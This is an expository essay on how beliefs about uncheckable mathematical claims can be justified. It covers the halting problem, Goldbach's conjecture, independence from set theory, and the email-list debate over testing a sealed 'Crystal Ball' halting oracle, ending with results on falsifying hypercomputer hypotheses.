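# How to justify beliefs about mathematical and computational facts that cannot be checked directly

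## Why some mathematical and computational claims cannot be checked directly

Some mathematical and computational claims are definitely true or false, but the person who needs to know which cannot check them directly. The calculation may be too long for any computer, or the proof too long for any reader. Mathematicians have also shown that, for certain kinds of question, no single procedure can answer every case. Working out what can justify belief in such claims draws on mathematical logic, the theory of computation and the philosophy of evidence. An old conjecture about prime numbers illustrates most of the ideas needed.

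### A program that looks for a counterexample

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 is 5 + 23. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to a very large bound, but nobody had reported a proof or a counterexample by early December 2026.

A short program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and for each one tries every pair of smaller primes until it finds a pair that adds up to that number. If no pair works, the program stops. It therefore stops if the conjecture is false and runs for ever if the conjecture is true, so anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

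Here, "program" means a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing conceived it in 1936. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* describes an infinite tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that works on one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table of rules determines whether the machine halts or continues and, if it continues, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. This simple machine can carry out any computation that a program in an ordinary programming language can.

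The Goldbach program needs very few states. Leng (2024) proved in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture* that a 27-state machine proposed by an anonymous programmer halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Leng wrote the proof in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof), and later cut the machine to 25 states. This work does not bring a solution to the conjecture nearer. The notes to Leng's code repository, *goldbach_tm*, include a warning that the 25-state machine is harder to understand than the conjecture.

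Goldbach's conjecture is a universal claim, meaning a claim that every natural number passes a given mechanical test. One failure refutes a universal claim, but no finite number of successes proves it. Any such claim can be turned into a question about whether a program halts, by having the program test the numbers in order and stop at the first failure. Many open questions lack this form. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A long stretch of numbers without such a pair does not refute it, since the next pair may lie further on. For this reason, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin told Robert Marks in *Could Chaitin's Number Prove Goldbach's Conjecture At Last?* that the twin prime question is not equivalent to a halting problem.

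### Why no program solves the halting problem

The halting problem is the task of determining whether any given program eventually stops. A program that could do this would settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other universal claim whose individual cases a program can check. No such program exists. The proof is short and relies on the fact that a program's text is data, which another program can take as input.

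1. Suppose that there is a program H which takes the text of any program together with an input, always stops, and correctly outputs "halts" or "never halts".
2. Use H to build a program D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "never halts", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops for ever. If H outputs "never halts", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

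Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether that row's program halts on that column's text. The diagonal cells record what each program does when given its own text. D does the opposite in every case, so it cannot be any of the programs in the table, even though the table contains every program.

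### Seeing a halt and proving that none will come

Anyone with enough time can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but running a program cannot confirm that it never halts. For example, a program that has searched for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture for a year without success might still find one the next day. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) discusses devices that might outperform every Turing machine and points out that only a proof can verify that a program never halts.

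Sometimes it is easy to prove that a program never halts. A machine that returns to the same state, head position and tape as before will repeat itself for ever. But within any one axiom system, some programs that never halt cannot be proved to run for ever. Suppose that ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. ZF is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. If a program halts, ZF can prove that it does, because a record of the run is enough. Since ZF is consistent, it cannot also prove that the program runs for ever.

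At least one program runs forever without ZF being able to prove that it does. If ZF could prove this for every program that never halts, a machine could solve the halting problem by alternately running a given program for one more step and generating the next ZF proof. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never halts would appear. But no machine can solve the halting problem. The same argument applies to any consistent system that can describe finite runs and whose proofs a machine can list, so a new axiom may settle one program but will always leave others unsettled.

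Logicians have built explicit examples. Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gave the first, a machine with 7,910 states, though it relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. The smallest listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* has 215 states and dates from 21 October 2026. Machines of this kind generate all the proofs of ZF and halt if they find a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, such a machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, because by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

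Consistency gives less assurance about a proof that a program *halts*, because consistent axioms can prove this of a program that runs forever. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C∗-algebras* (2018) explains why in an appendix. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent", but the enlarged system proves that the 215-state machine halts. The number of steps in that supposed run is "nonstandard", meaning that the axioms allow it but nobody could reach it by counting. To trust a proof of halting without seeing the run, one has to believe that the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

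### Four obstacles

No general method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it halts. This does not rule out an answer for any particular program. In *Busy Beaver Updates*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained to a reader that a function is uncomputable when no single algorithm yields all its values, but people can still work out particular values. Stérin and The bbchallenge Collaboration (2025), in *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and determined whether each one halts when it starts on a tape of zeros. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Because no general method exists, there is no guarantee that the methods that worked on those machines will work on the next one.

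In other cases a method exists but takes too long. A program can compute any decimal digit of e using a series taught in school. Leitsch and his co-authors consider the claim that the digit at position 10^(10^(10^10)) is a 5. The program would eventually find this digit, but no computer that anyone could build would be able to finish the computation. For practical purposes, they regard the claim as no easier to verify than one about an uncomputable number. The time needed depends partly on the method. For example, one formula for π gives distant digits in certain bases without computing all the earlier ones.

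A claim may also have a proof that nobody can read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge does not yet understand all of it.

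Finally, the answer may come from a sealed device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. In *Crystal Ball Theory*, Friedman (2004) imagined that aliens had left one in the Nevada desert, with a shield that destroys the contents if anyone breaks it. The logician Martin Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, replied by supposing that someone feeds it the Goldbach machine and it outputs "doesn't halt". He asked whether this would prove Goldbach's conjecture "to anyone's satisfaction", and added that it would be another matter if the aliens explained how the device works. This obstacle differs from the unreadable proof because a second program can go through seventeen million lines of Lean, whereas the device gives only its answer.

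### Routes that are short and routes that are shortest

Computer scientists have a theory of how time limits computation, and its central question is about checking answers. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have a short certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time and that exists only when the correct answer is yes.

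Suppose a driver has to visit 25 towns and return to the first. To check that a proposed route is under 100 km, one adds up the distances. The route is its own certificate, so the problem of deciding whether a route under 100 km exists is in NP. To check that the route is the shortest, one has to rule out every alternative, and there are about 3 × 10^23 of them. A computer that measured a billion routes a second would need nearly ten million years. A shorter route is enough to disprove the claim that a route is the shortest, but nobody knows a general way to supply a short certificate when the claim is true. Goldbach's conjecture is similar, because one counterexample would disprove it but the absence of counterexamples is hard to establish, although the search for a shorter route is finite.

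Cleverer methods avoid measuring the rival tours one at a time, but they can still require an enormous amount of computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June researchers had established that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, and on 20 May 2004 they established that none was shorter at all. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

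Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open question in early December 2026. If they are the same, checking that a route is the shortest can also be done in polynomial time, by running a fast algorithm to find out whether a shorter one exists. Two recent advances are closely related to the question but don't answer it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of finding settings for a set of switches that meet a long list of conditions. These algorithms are fast enough to refute a standard assumption about how quickly the running time grows in the worst case, but an algorithm can be that fast without running in polynomial time. In November both companies proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. That result is about computing a large formula that encodes all the routes on a map together, and a program that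 only has to find out whether one short route exists doesn't need to compute that formula.

### True, proved and justified

Helsgaun's tour was the shortest possible from the day he found it, but nobody proved this for fourteen months. During that time people could have good grounds for believing that the tour was at least very nearly the shortest, and from June 2003 they had a firm bound on how much longer it could be than the shortest tour. So whether a claim is true, whether it has been proved, and whether a particular person is justified in believing it are three separate questions.

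On the usual view, a mathematical claim can be true even if it has not been proved. Scott Aaronson defends this view in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*. He argues that either some Turing machine solves 3-SAT in polynomial time or none does, even if the standard axioms turn out to be too weak to settle which. He replies to people who deny that questions of arithmetic have definite answers that whether a proof exists is itself a question of arithmetic, so they cannot say definitely what follows from the axioms either. A reader objected that some questions about provability might have definite answers and others not. This objection has some force against an argument about all arithmetical questions, but less against one about universal claims such as Goldbach's conjecture. Anyone who says it is indefinite whether a program that searches for a counterexample will ever halt has to explain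 how a program could neither stop at some step nor run forever.

Whether a belief is justified depends on who holds it and what evidence they have. Mathematicians who trust ZF have good reason to believe that the 215-state machine runs forever, though ZF contains no proof of it. Conversely, a proof may be publicly available but give no justification to someone who can neither understand it nor find out whether anyone has checked it.

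Evidence comes in degrees, so reasonable belief does too. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, which is a credence of 0.98 or 0.99. This number measures Maynard's confidence in the proof, which is itself either correct or not. People also hold high credences when there is no proof. When someone in the discussion of Leng's Goldbach machine asked whether it halts, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered "No", then added that he hadn't verified his answer.

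Credences about mathematics fit awkwardly into standard probability theory, in which anything that follows logically from what is certain has probability 1. In 1859, a perfect reasoner who was certain of the axioms would have given the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 1 if it follows from them. People and computers have to work out each consequence, and until they do, an intermediate credence can be the reasonable one.

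## Testing a sealed device that is said to solve the halting problem

No program solves the halting problem, but a physical device need not be a program. In a 1958 textbook, which Leitsch and colleagues quote, Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out that visitors from another planet would some day give us a device that computes an uncomputable function. Such a device is called a hypercomputer, and one that correctly answers every instance of the halting problem is called a halting oracle. Anyone who received one would still have to find out whether it worked, which philosophers call the verification problem.

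### The Crystal Ball

In February 2004, Friedman posted a story to an email list on the foundations of mathematics about the Crystal Ball, a sealed device in the Nevada desert. According to a message from the aliens in the story, the user types in a Turing machine with at most 100 "quadruples", and within moments the screen shows HALTS or DOES NOT HALT. A quadruple is a single instruction that applies when the machine is in a certain state and reads a certain symbol. It tells the machine to write a symbol or move one square, and which state to go into next. The aliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers and are working on a model that takes 200 quadruples. Friedman (2004) explained in *Re: Crystal Ball Theory* that the limit of 100 was a guess at what a major effort could achieve. He had not worked out how many quadruples any particular question needs.

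Davis believed that he could fit the Goldbach program within the limit, and Leng's 25-state machine confirms that it fits. With two symbols, the machine has at most 50 rules. A rule that both writes and moves splits into two quadruples, so the machine needs at most 100 quadruples.

Davis also pointed out that the size limit removes the conceptual problems with hypercomputers. More than 10^230 programs fall within the limit, but their number is finite, so a finite list of correct answers exists. An ordinary computer that held the list could do everything the aliens promise. The ball therefore need not contradict any theorem, and people would value it because nobody on Earth knows which list is correct.

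Davis asked whether the ball could prove Goldbach's conjecture, and Friedman replied the same day. He claimed that suitable experiments would give a "proof" of the conjecture, even if the experimenters did not understand how the ball works. He said this "proof" would be less convincing than one would hope, but substantially more convincing than anything known in science and engineering outside mathematics. He added that learning how the ball works might not increase this certainty.

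### Other ways to get the answers right

The obvious test is to give the ball programs whose behaviour people already know. In Friedman's story, the ball has answered correctly in a handful of such trials, some based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Leitsch and his co-authors consider a test set of this kind, preferably one where the testers have proofs of the right answers. Even a perfect score would not verify that the device solves the halting problem, though a wrong answer would show that it doesn't. They suggest that if the device took no longer on questions with complicated proofs, this would at least be a sign of something unusual. However, a device that looked up its answers in a table would show the same pattern.

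In *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2004) based his objection on such a table. He imagined a second group of aliens who arrive soon after the first and call them charlatans. The newcomers say the first group has monitored human mathematics, knows everything that people have proved or could verify, and has stored the right answers in the ball. They once bought one of these balls and found it worthless, and they recommend their own product, a conventional computer 10^100 times as powerful as ours. Chow saw no real difference between believing one group and believing the other. The message that Friedman wrote for the ball even supports the newcomers' case, because the aliens mention in it that they regularly read the email list's archives.

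The philosopher Toby Ord had already raised a simpler version of this worry. In *Re: A Newtonian computing design* (2004), he wrote that if a friend turned up with a sealed box, we might suspect that someone had coded a lot of known theorems into it. He thought it would not be hard to find reasons to rule this out, but he didn't give any.

A more capable fake could correctly answer questions that nobody had solved. In 2005, on another email list, Wei Dai told a story in which aliens sell sealed halting oracles, and the computer scientist Hal Finney asked how well anyone could test one. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, Finney (2005) supposed that P equals NP and that the aliens have a fast algorithm for every NP problem. If people test the box on problems they have solved, success may show only that it has somewhat more computing power than they do. They could instead give it problems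 they can't solve and check its answers, but if they can check the answers quickly, the problems are in NP and the fast algorithm would pass too. Finney found it much less philosophically challenging to imagine that P equals NP than to imagine a true halting oracle. He added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

In a reply under the same title, Dai (2005) suggested using the box to search for a proof that settles whether P equals NP. This is a good test because people could check any proof without trusting the box, and a proof that the classes differ would rule out Finney's rival explanation, that the box is a fast NP solver. Dai also suggested choosing a solution at random and building a hard problem around it, such as a map whose shortest route the examiner already knows. This lets people check answers that they otherwise couldn't,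 but it doesn't rule out a fast NP solver, which could find shortest routes too.

A third possibility is that the ball contains the newcomers' conventional computer. It could run each program for an enormous number of steps, N, and show DOES NOT HALT if the program had not stopped by then. It would be wrong only about programs that halt after more than N steps. For five-state machines, an N equal to the known longest run is enough to get every answer right. Some finite N is also enough for all programs of 100 quadruples, but no computer could run that long. To show that the device is wrong, somebody has to know that a particular program halts after step N without having watched it halt.

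Chow (2004), in *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more*, accepted that clever testing might catch a device that gave wrong answers about what happens within 10^100 steps. He thought this would only raise the finite limit on what people can probe, since he doubted that any finite certificate could show a weaker party that a program never halts. He was happy to use such a device as far as its power went, but he didn't think its owners would have learned anything about hypercomputers.

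### Friedman's randomised test

Friedman called the idea that the aliens had fooled us "paranoia" and thought that mathematicians could refute it. Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, first proposed asking the second group of aliens for a program that the ball gets wrong. If they had really taken a ball apart and found it was a fraud, they should be able to supply such a program.

The size limit might prevent them from doing so. In *Reply to Timothy Chow* (2004), Stephen Cook answered a related question about problems that require exponential time. Given the text of any program that is supposed to solve such a problem in polynomial time, he showed how to construct an input that exposes it. The input uses the diagonal argument again, encoding a question about what the program does when it is given its own text, so it has to contain that program. If the software in the ball is much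 longer than 100 quadruples, a program built this way to expose it won't fit on the keyboard. The second group could know that the ball was a fraud and still have no permitted program that showed it.

Friedman's main proposal did not depend on anyone's having looked inside. Friedman (2004), in *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more*, described a testing programme for a ball that accepts 200 quadruples:

1. After the ball turns up, mathematicians agree on a testing predicate P(n). For each number n, P(n) is a universal claim that top mathematicians would find interesting enough to work on. For every 100-bit n (a number with 100 binary digits), the program that searches for a counterexample to P(n) fits within 200 quadruples.
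2. Officials draw 100-bit numbers at random and offer a prize for settling P(n) for each number drawn.
3. The prizes take about a century each to win, on average, and the proofs include some of the deepest mathematics ever done. After about 100 draws, mathematicians have won every prize.
4. Whenever P(n) turned out to be false, they also proved that its smallest counterexample is larger than the hundredth Ackermann number. The Ackermann numbers grow so fast that after the first few terms nobody could write them out in digits.
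5. The ball's answers match the proofs every time.

Friedman concluded that the ball is correct, at least about P(n) for 100-bit numbers n.

The random draw guards against Chow's charlatans. There are more than 10^29 numbers of 100 bits, so a list of what humans had proved before the ball arrived would almost certainly contain none of the ones drawn. Friedman did not say whether the ball answers before or after the mathematicians, but it needs to answer first, because otherwise aliens who read the archives could pass the published results on to it. The condition about Ackermann numbers guards against the computer that runs each program for N steps. Unless N were larger than the hundredth Ackermann number, that computer would wrongly show DOES NOT HALT for every false P(n) in the test.

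The test does not rule out Finney's alternative, that the ball is a fast NP solver rather than a hypercomputer. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is an NP question, because a program can check a proposed proof quickly. Every question in the test turned out to have a proof that people could write down, so a fast NP solver could have found those proofs too. This does not undermine Friedman's conclusion that the ball's answers are correct, because an answer that comes from a proof is correct whatever produced it. Someone who only wants to know P(n) for another random n therefore has good reason to trust the ball's answer.

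However, the argument for Friedman's original claim is much weaker for Goldbach's conjecture, which is not a random P(n). Chow had objected that mathematicians already believe many things on similar evidence, such as that a large number is prime because it passed a randomised test. Friedman replied that the rigour of prime tests can be formalised, and that he wanted evidence from the ball to match it. In a standard prime test, every number that isn't prime has at least a known chance of failing each round, so repeated passes make the risk of error for that number as small as one likes. Friedman's draws limit only the share of wrong answers across all n, and don't bound the risk of error on a single question chosen for its importance. Even the limit on the share is loose, since a ball that was wrong about one n in a hundred would still have more than a one-in-three chance of a perfect score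 in 100 draws.

Friedman recognised part of this difficulty. He wanted testing predicates that covered more and more of what people want to know, but he saw that the most general choice, "the small program with code number n never halts", would not work, because for most n the question is presumably not hard. Programs drawn at random would mostly stop at once or obviously loop.

Even one suitable predicate is hard to find. Chow (2004), in *Candidates for Harvey Friedman's Pi^0_1 formula P(n)*, noted that each case must interest mathematicians and the pattern of true and false cases must be complicated. The closest candidate he could think of was the homotopy groups of spheres, which classify the ways of wrapping a sphere of one dimension around a sphere of another. Joe Shipman (2004), in a reply under the same title, pointed out that E. H. Brown had shown how to compute them all in a 1957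 paper. Chow (2004), in *Re: Candidates for Harvey Friedman's Pi^0_1 formula P(n)*, agreed that he had been wrong. He knew of families of questions that no program can settle, such as those about whole-number solutions of equations, but none in which every case was interesting.

Friedman also offered an optional addition to the story, in which mathematicians had proved that no circuit small enough to fit in the Milky Way could settle P(n) for randomly chosen 100-bit numbers. No table or ordinary computer inside the ball could then have passed the test. But people did settle P(n) for every number drawn, so Friedman noted that this version also seems to prove that human intelligence goes beyond any deterministic computation. That is a good reason to doubt that people could settle every number drawn if such a proof existed. Mathematicians' brains also fit inside the galaxy, and unless they do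 something that no circuit can imitate, a large enough circuit could do a century of their work.

### Whether an explanation would help

Davis had said that it would be another matter if the aliens explained how the ball works. People on the same email list had argued about this in 1998, after Anatoly Vorobey asked how anyone could prove that a device always solves the halting problem correctly. Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, answered that the proof would work as it does for an ordinary computer, within a mathematical theory of physics. Physicists would need a theory in which experiments can measure some quantity that no program can compute. If the theory passed its experimental tests and physicists accepted it, they could deduce from it that a particular apparatus computes an uncomputable function. Shipman thought that a record of consistent answers would not be fully satisfactory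 without such an explanation.

Shipman's example is the ratio of the half-lives of two kinds of atom, which one can measure by counting decays in a very large sample. A physical theory might equate such a ratio with a number that no program can compute. But the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of decays counted, so each further binary digit requires about four times as many, and fifty digits would take around 10^30 decays. Shipman conceded that this "isn't a very good kind" of uncomputability, though he thought that physics didn't rule out more practical kinds.

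Vorobey (1998), in a reply under the same title, rejected the comparison with ordinary computers. He argued that when people prove that a computer solves a problem correctly, they are proving that an algorithm does, and the proof doesn't involve physics. Mathematicians would not accept a proof that depended on current physics, he said, because current physics might be wrong. He imagined someone giving the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy a modern computer in a box he could not open. Cauchy could devise physical theories to explain why its answers were always right, but he probably wouldn't regard them as a proof that the computer would always be right.

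Vorobey was right about what mathematicians call a proof, but the proof covers only the algorithm. Anyone who relies on an answer from a particular computer also relies on the chips doing what the algorithm requires, and the reasons for believing they do come from physics and engineering. Ord had argued similarly in *Hypercomputation* (2002) that nobody can be more confident in a checking process than in the physical theory that underlies it. The story about Cauchy also helps Shipman's side a little, because the box in it works, and after enough checks Cauchy would be sensible to use it even without a proof.

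The argument resumed in February 2004, when Chow proposed that computations people can verify by finite means give a certainty that other computations cannot. Ord (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, saw no reason to accept this. He asked Chow to imagine a machine that uses some infinite process to answer halting questions. People have used its answers for a thousand years and checked them with the most powerful classical computers without noticing an error. Physics has been stable for all that time and explains how the machine works. Ord asked whether Chow would still refuse to accept the machine's answers.

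The thousand years of checking are weaker evidence than the physical theory of how the machine works. The classical computers would notice if a program stopped after the machine had answered "never halts", but if the machine answered "halts" for a program that runs forever, they would keep waiting without detecting the error. A fake device that ran each program for longer than the checkers' computers could run it would also have no detected errors. Only the theory gives people a reason to expect right answers in cases they cannot check.

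Chow (2004), in a reply under the same title, said that he would trust such a machine "at some level". He called experimental testing the gold standard for choosing between physical theories, and everything else silver. Anyone can confirm that 34 × 27 = 918 in a finite number of steps, but nobody can confirm in this way that a program never halts. Any finite set of data therefore fits both the theory that the machine works and a theory on which it doesn't. In *Re: A Newtonian computing design* (2004), Chow added that physicists test theories only within the range they can measure, whereas hypercomputer designs typically need the theory to hold at scales arbitrarily far below that range. This seems to be the strongest objection to Shipman's route. It is weaker against the Crystal Ball, which answers only finitely many questions and so might need only finite precision, though that precision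 could still be far beyond what physicists can test.

Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, worried that his own argument went too far, because nobody can test an ordinary computer on every multiplication either. Its behaviour so far fits the rules of multiplication, but it also fits endless other rules that agree with multiplication on every case anyone has tried. By the next day he had decided that this was irrelevant and that the real issue was whether people can verify individual answers. This is a reasonable reply. A person can check the computer's answer to 34 × 27 by counting out 34 rows of 27 marbles, but only a proof could confirm that the Goldbach program runs forever. The distinction is less clear for very long finite calculations, since nobody can check those by counting either.

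*Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* (2005), by Karl Svozil, argues that the verification problem reduces to the problem of induction, which is how a finite number of observations can justify a belief about cases that nobody has observed. The law of gravity faces the same problem, and Friedman compared the ball only with science. But physicists usually extend a law to cases that resemble the ones they have tested, and halting questions have no such uniformity. Two programs can differ by one instruction, and one may stop within a minute while whether the other stops is a question that mathematicians have failed to answer for centuries.

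### Which way support flows

Chow ended his first post of February 2004 with a puzzle. He imagined adding to ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) an axiom that some "humongous" infinite set exists. Such axioms make the theory stronger, but the stronger it is, the less obvious its consistency. A supposed halting oracle is then asked whether a program that searches the theory's proofs for a contradiction will ever halt, and it prints "No". Chow offered three interpretations. The answer might increase your confidence that the theory is consistent. Your existing confidence in the theory might instead increase your confidence in the device and the physics behind it. Or you might have learned nothing about either.

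In a later post, Chow added a sceptic who is sure that ZFC is inconsistent. The sceptic hears the device's answer and declares that the experiment has refuted the physical theory that predicted the device would work. Chow saw no experiment that could show whether the sceptic or the device's owner was right.

The answer "No" rules out only the possibility that the device works and the theory is inconsistent. Suppose that, before the device answers, whether it works is independent of whether the theory is consistent, and that a device that doesn't work gives each answer half the time, whatever the truth. The table shows how the answer changes the credences of three people who start with different ones.

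| | Theory is consistent: before | After | Device works: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer in the theory, unsure about the device | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Sceptic about the theory, unsure about the device | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Sceptic about the theory, nearly sure of the device | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

For the believer, Chow's first two interpretations are both right, because the theory and the device support each other. The first sceptic reacts much as Chow described and mostly loses faith in the device. The second starts with the same doubts about the theory but ends up almost certain that it is consistent. Chow's third interpretation suits someone who was already sure that the device is a fake, since the answer then changes none of their beliefs. So people can learn new mathematics from the device only if, before they ask, they have strong grounds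 for trusting it on questions of this kind. A perfect score on Friedman's P(n) would not be enough by itself, because a question about a humongous set is not a random draw from P(n).

The figures also depend on what a device that doesn't work would do. Suppose the device is either a working oracle or a fake built by charlatans who know what mathematicians expect, so that the fake is certain to print "No" here. The believer's credence in the theory still rises, to 0.95, but the credence in the device falls from 0.50 to 0.47, because a fake was more likely than a working oracle to print "No".

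## What a finite number of observations can refute

No finite number of right answers proves that a device solves the halting problem, just as no finite number of observations proves a scientific law. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a hypothesis is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. Every universal claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is falsifiable in this sense. "This sealed device is a halting oracle" looks falsifiable too, since one wrong answer would refute it.

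Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, give an exact standard for refutation. A method refutes a hypothesis with certainty if, whatever the data are, it eventually rejects the hypothesis when it is false and never rejects it when it is true. The relevant methods here are programs with no time limit, so a hypothesis can be falsifiable in this sense even if refuting it would take longer than the age of the universe.

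### Errors that a tester can and cannot expose

If a device answers only "halts" or "never halts", running the program will eventually expose a wrong "never halts". It will never expose a wrong "halts", because however long the tester waits, they can't rule out that the program will halt later.

A tester can sometimes refute a wrong "halts" without waiting, by proving that the program runs forever. A device that answered "halts" to everything would fail as soon as someone asked about an obvious endless loop. But some programs run forever even though the tester's axioms are too weak to prove it. One example is the 215-state machine for ZF, since nobody who reasons from ZF alone can expose a wrong "halts" about it. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson considers adding the axiom that the system is consistent. The tester could then expose that error, but not a wrong answer about the corresponding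 machine for the enlarged system.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a repair. She defined a constructive halting oracle, which must support every claim that a program halts by naming a number of steps within which it does so. For a program that never halts, it gives a special "null" answer. A tester can now expose every error:

- If the device gives the null answer and the program halts, running the program will eventually show this.
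- If the device names a number n and the program does not halt within n steps, running it for n steps will show this.

The same idea works for questions that are harder than halting. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is not a universal claim, but we can require a device that declares it true to supply a pair of twin primes beyond any number the tester chooses. If the conjecture is false, the device will fail once the tester chooses a large enough number. If the device declares the conjecture false, it must name a number beyond which there are no twin primes, and the tester can search for a pair beyond that number. Taylor showed that this extends to statements with any number of alternations between "for every" and "there exists". The device and the tester take turns choosing numbers, and a wrong device loses if the tester chooses well.

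Taylor concluded that people who accept falsifiable hypotheses as meaningful cannot dismiss hypercomputers as meaningless, however unlikely physics makes them.

### Digits that never stop

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of intelligent agents, objected that nobody can observe an arbitrary whole number all at once. An observer takes in a limited amount of information per second, so a large number has to arrive digit by digit. The observer doesn't know in advance how many digits to expect, and a faulty device might keep printing digits forever.

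Kosoy's example of such a device uses non-standard models of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfy these axioms, but so do other collections of objects, called non-standard models. Each contains all the ordinary numbers plus extra objects that are larger than any ordinary number. These extra objects also count as numbers under the axioms, so they can be added and multiplied, and each is either odd or even.

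We can show that such models exist by introducing a name c for a new number and adding the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on for every ordinary number. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms. But for any finite set of them, we can satisfy them all by letting c be a large enough ordinary number, so no such proof exists. Any consistent set of axioms of this kind has a model, and in a model of these axioms c is larger than every ordinary number.

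Suppose a device answers according to what is true in a non-standard model, and a tester asks it whether a program that searches for a contradiction in PA halts. The program never halts, because PA is consistent. In some non-standard models, however, it halts after a number of steps that is one of the extra objects. A device that follows such a model answers "halts" and begins to print the number of steps, but the digits never end. If the tester asks whether the number is greater than a trillion, or whether it is even, the replies will be consistent with one another and with every theorem of PA. The device is also right about every program that really halts, since PA can prove that those programs halt. Kosoy concluded that a tester who assumes nothing beyond PA cannot distinguish this device from a true oracle.

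A tester might set a deadline by rejecting any device that prints more than a certain number of digits for a program of a given length. This fails because of a theorem by Leitsch and colleagues about sets that no program can decide but whose members all have proofs. One example is the set of programs that halt, where a record of the run is a proof. The theorem is that no computable function of a statement's length gives a proof length that is always sufficient. If one did, a program could decide such a set by calculating the limit, listing the finitely many proofs up to that length and checking whether any of them proved the statement.

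The same argument applies to digits. If a program could calculate how many digits a true oracle might need, another program could solve the halting problem by running each machine for the largest number of steps that fits in that many digits. Any computable deadline would therefore lead us to reject a true oracle on some questions. The theorem also means that no device, however powerful, can always supply short certificates for its answers.

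### Why a complete hypothesis must be computable

Kosoy described the problem with digits as a special case of a general theorem about complete hypotheses, which determine every answer a device will ever give. If a program can test a complete hypothesis in the limit, so that its credence tends to 1 when the hypothesis is true and to 0 when it is false, then another program can compute all the answers the hypothesis predicts. "This device is a halting oracle" is a complete hypothesis, but no program can compute the answers it predicts, so no program can test it in the limit.

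The proof is simplest for a test that refutes with certainty. Put all the questions in a fixed order, so that the device's answers form an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and let s be the sequence that the hypothesis predicts. Suppose that a program R reads a sequence bit by bit, never rejects s, and eventually rejects every other sequence. The following procedure then finds the first n bits of s:

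1. List all 2^n strings of n bits. One of them is the beginning of s.
2. Extend the strings in every possible way, one bit at a time. Run R on each extension, for more steps at each new length, and cross out those that R rejects.
3. When all the surviving extensions begin with the same n bits, output those bits.

R never rejects s, so the right string always survives. Every wrong string eventually drops out. To see why, suppose one had surviving extensions of every length. These extensions would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point, and by Kőnig's lemma such a tree contains an infinite path. This path would be a sequence that begins with the wrong string and that R never rejects, but R rejects every sequence except s. So the procedure always finishes, and s is computable.

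Kelly and Schulte prove the version for tests in the limit. Such a test may change its verdict any number of times, as long as it settles on acceptance exactly when the hypothesis is true. This covers Kosoy's case, because one can count any credence above one half as acceptance. They apply the result to the halting problem and find that a program can still meet a weaker standard by settling on *rejection* exactly when the device is wrong.

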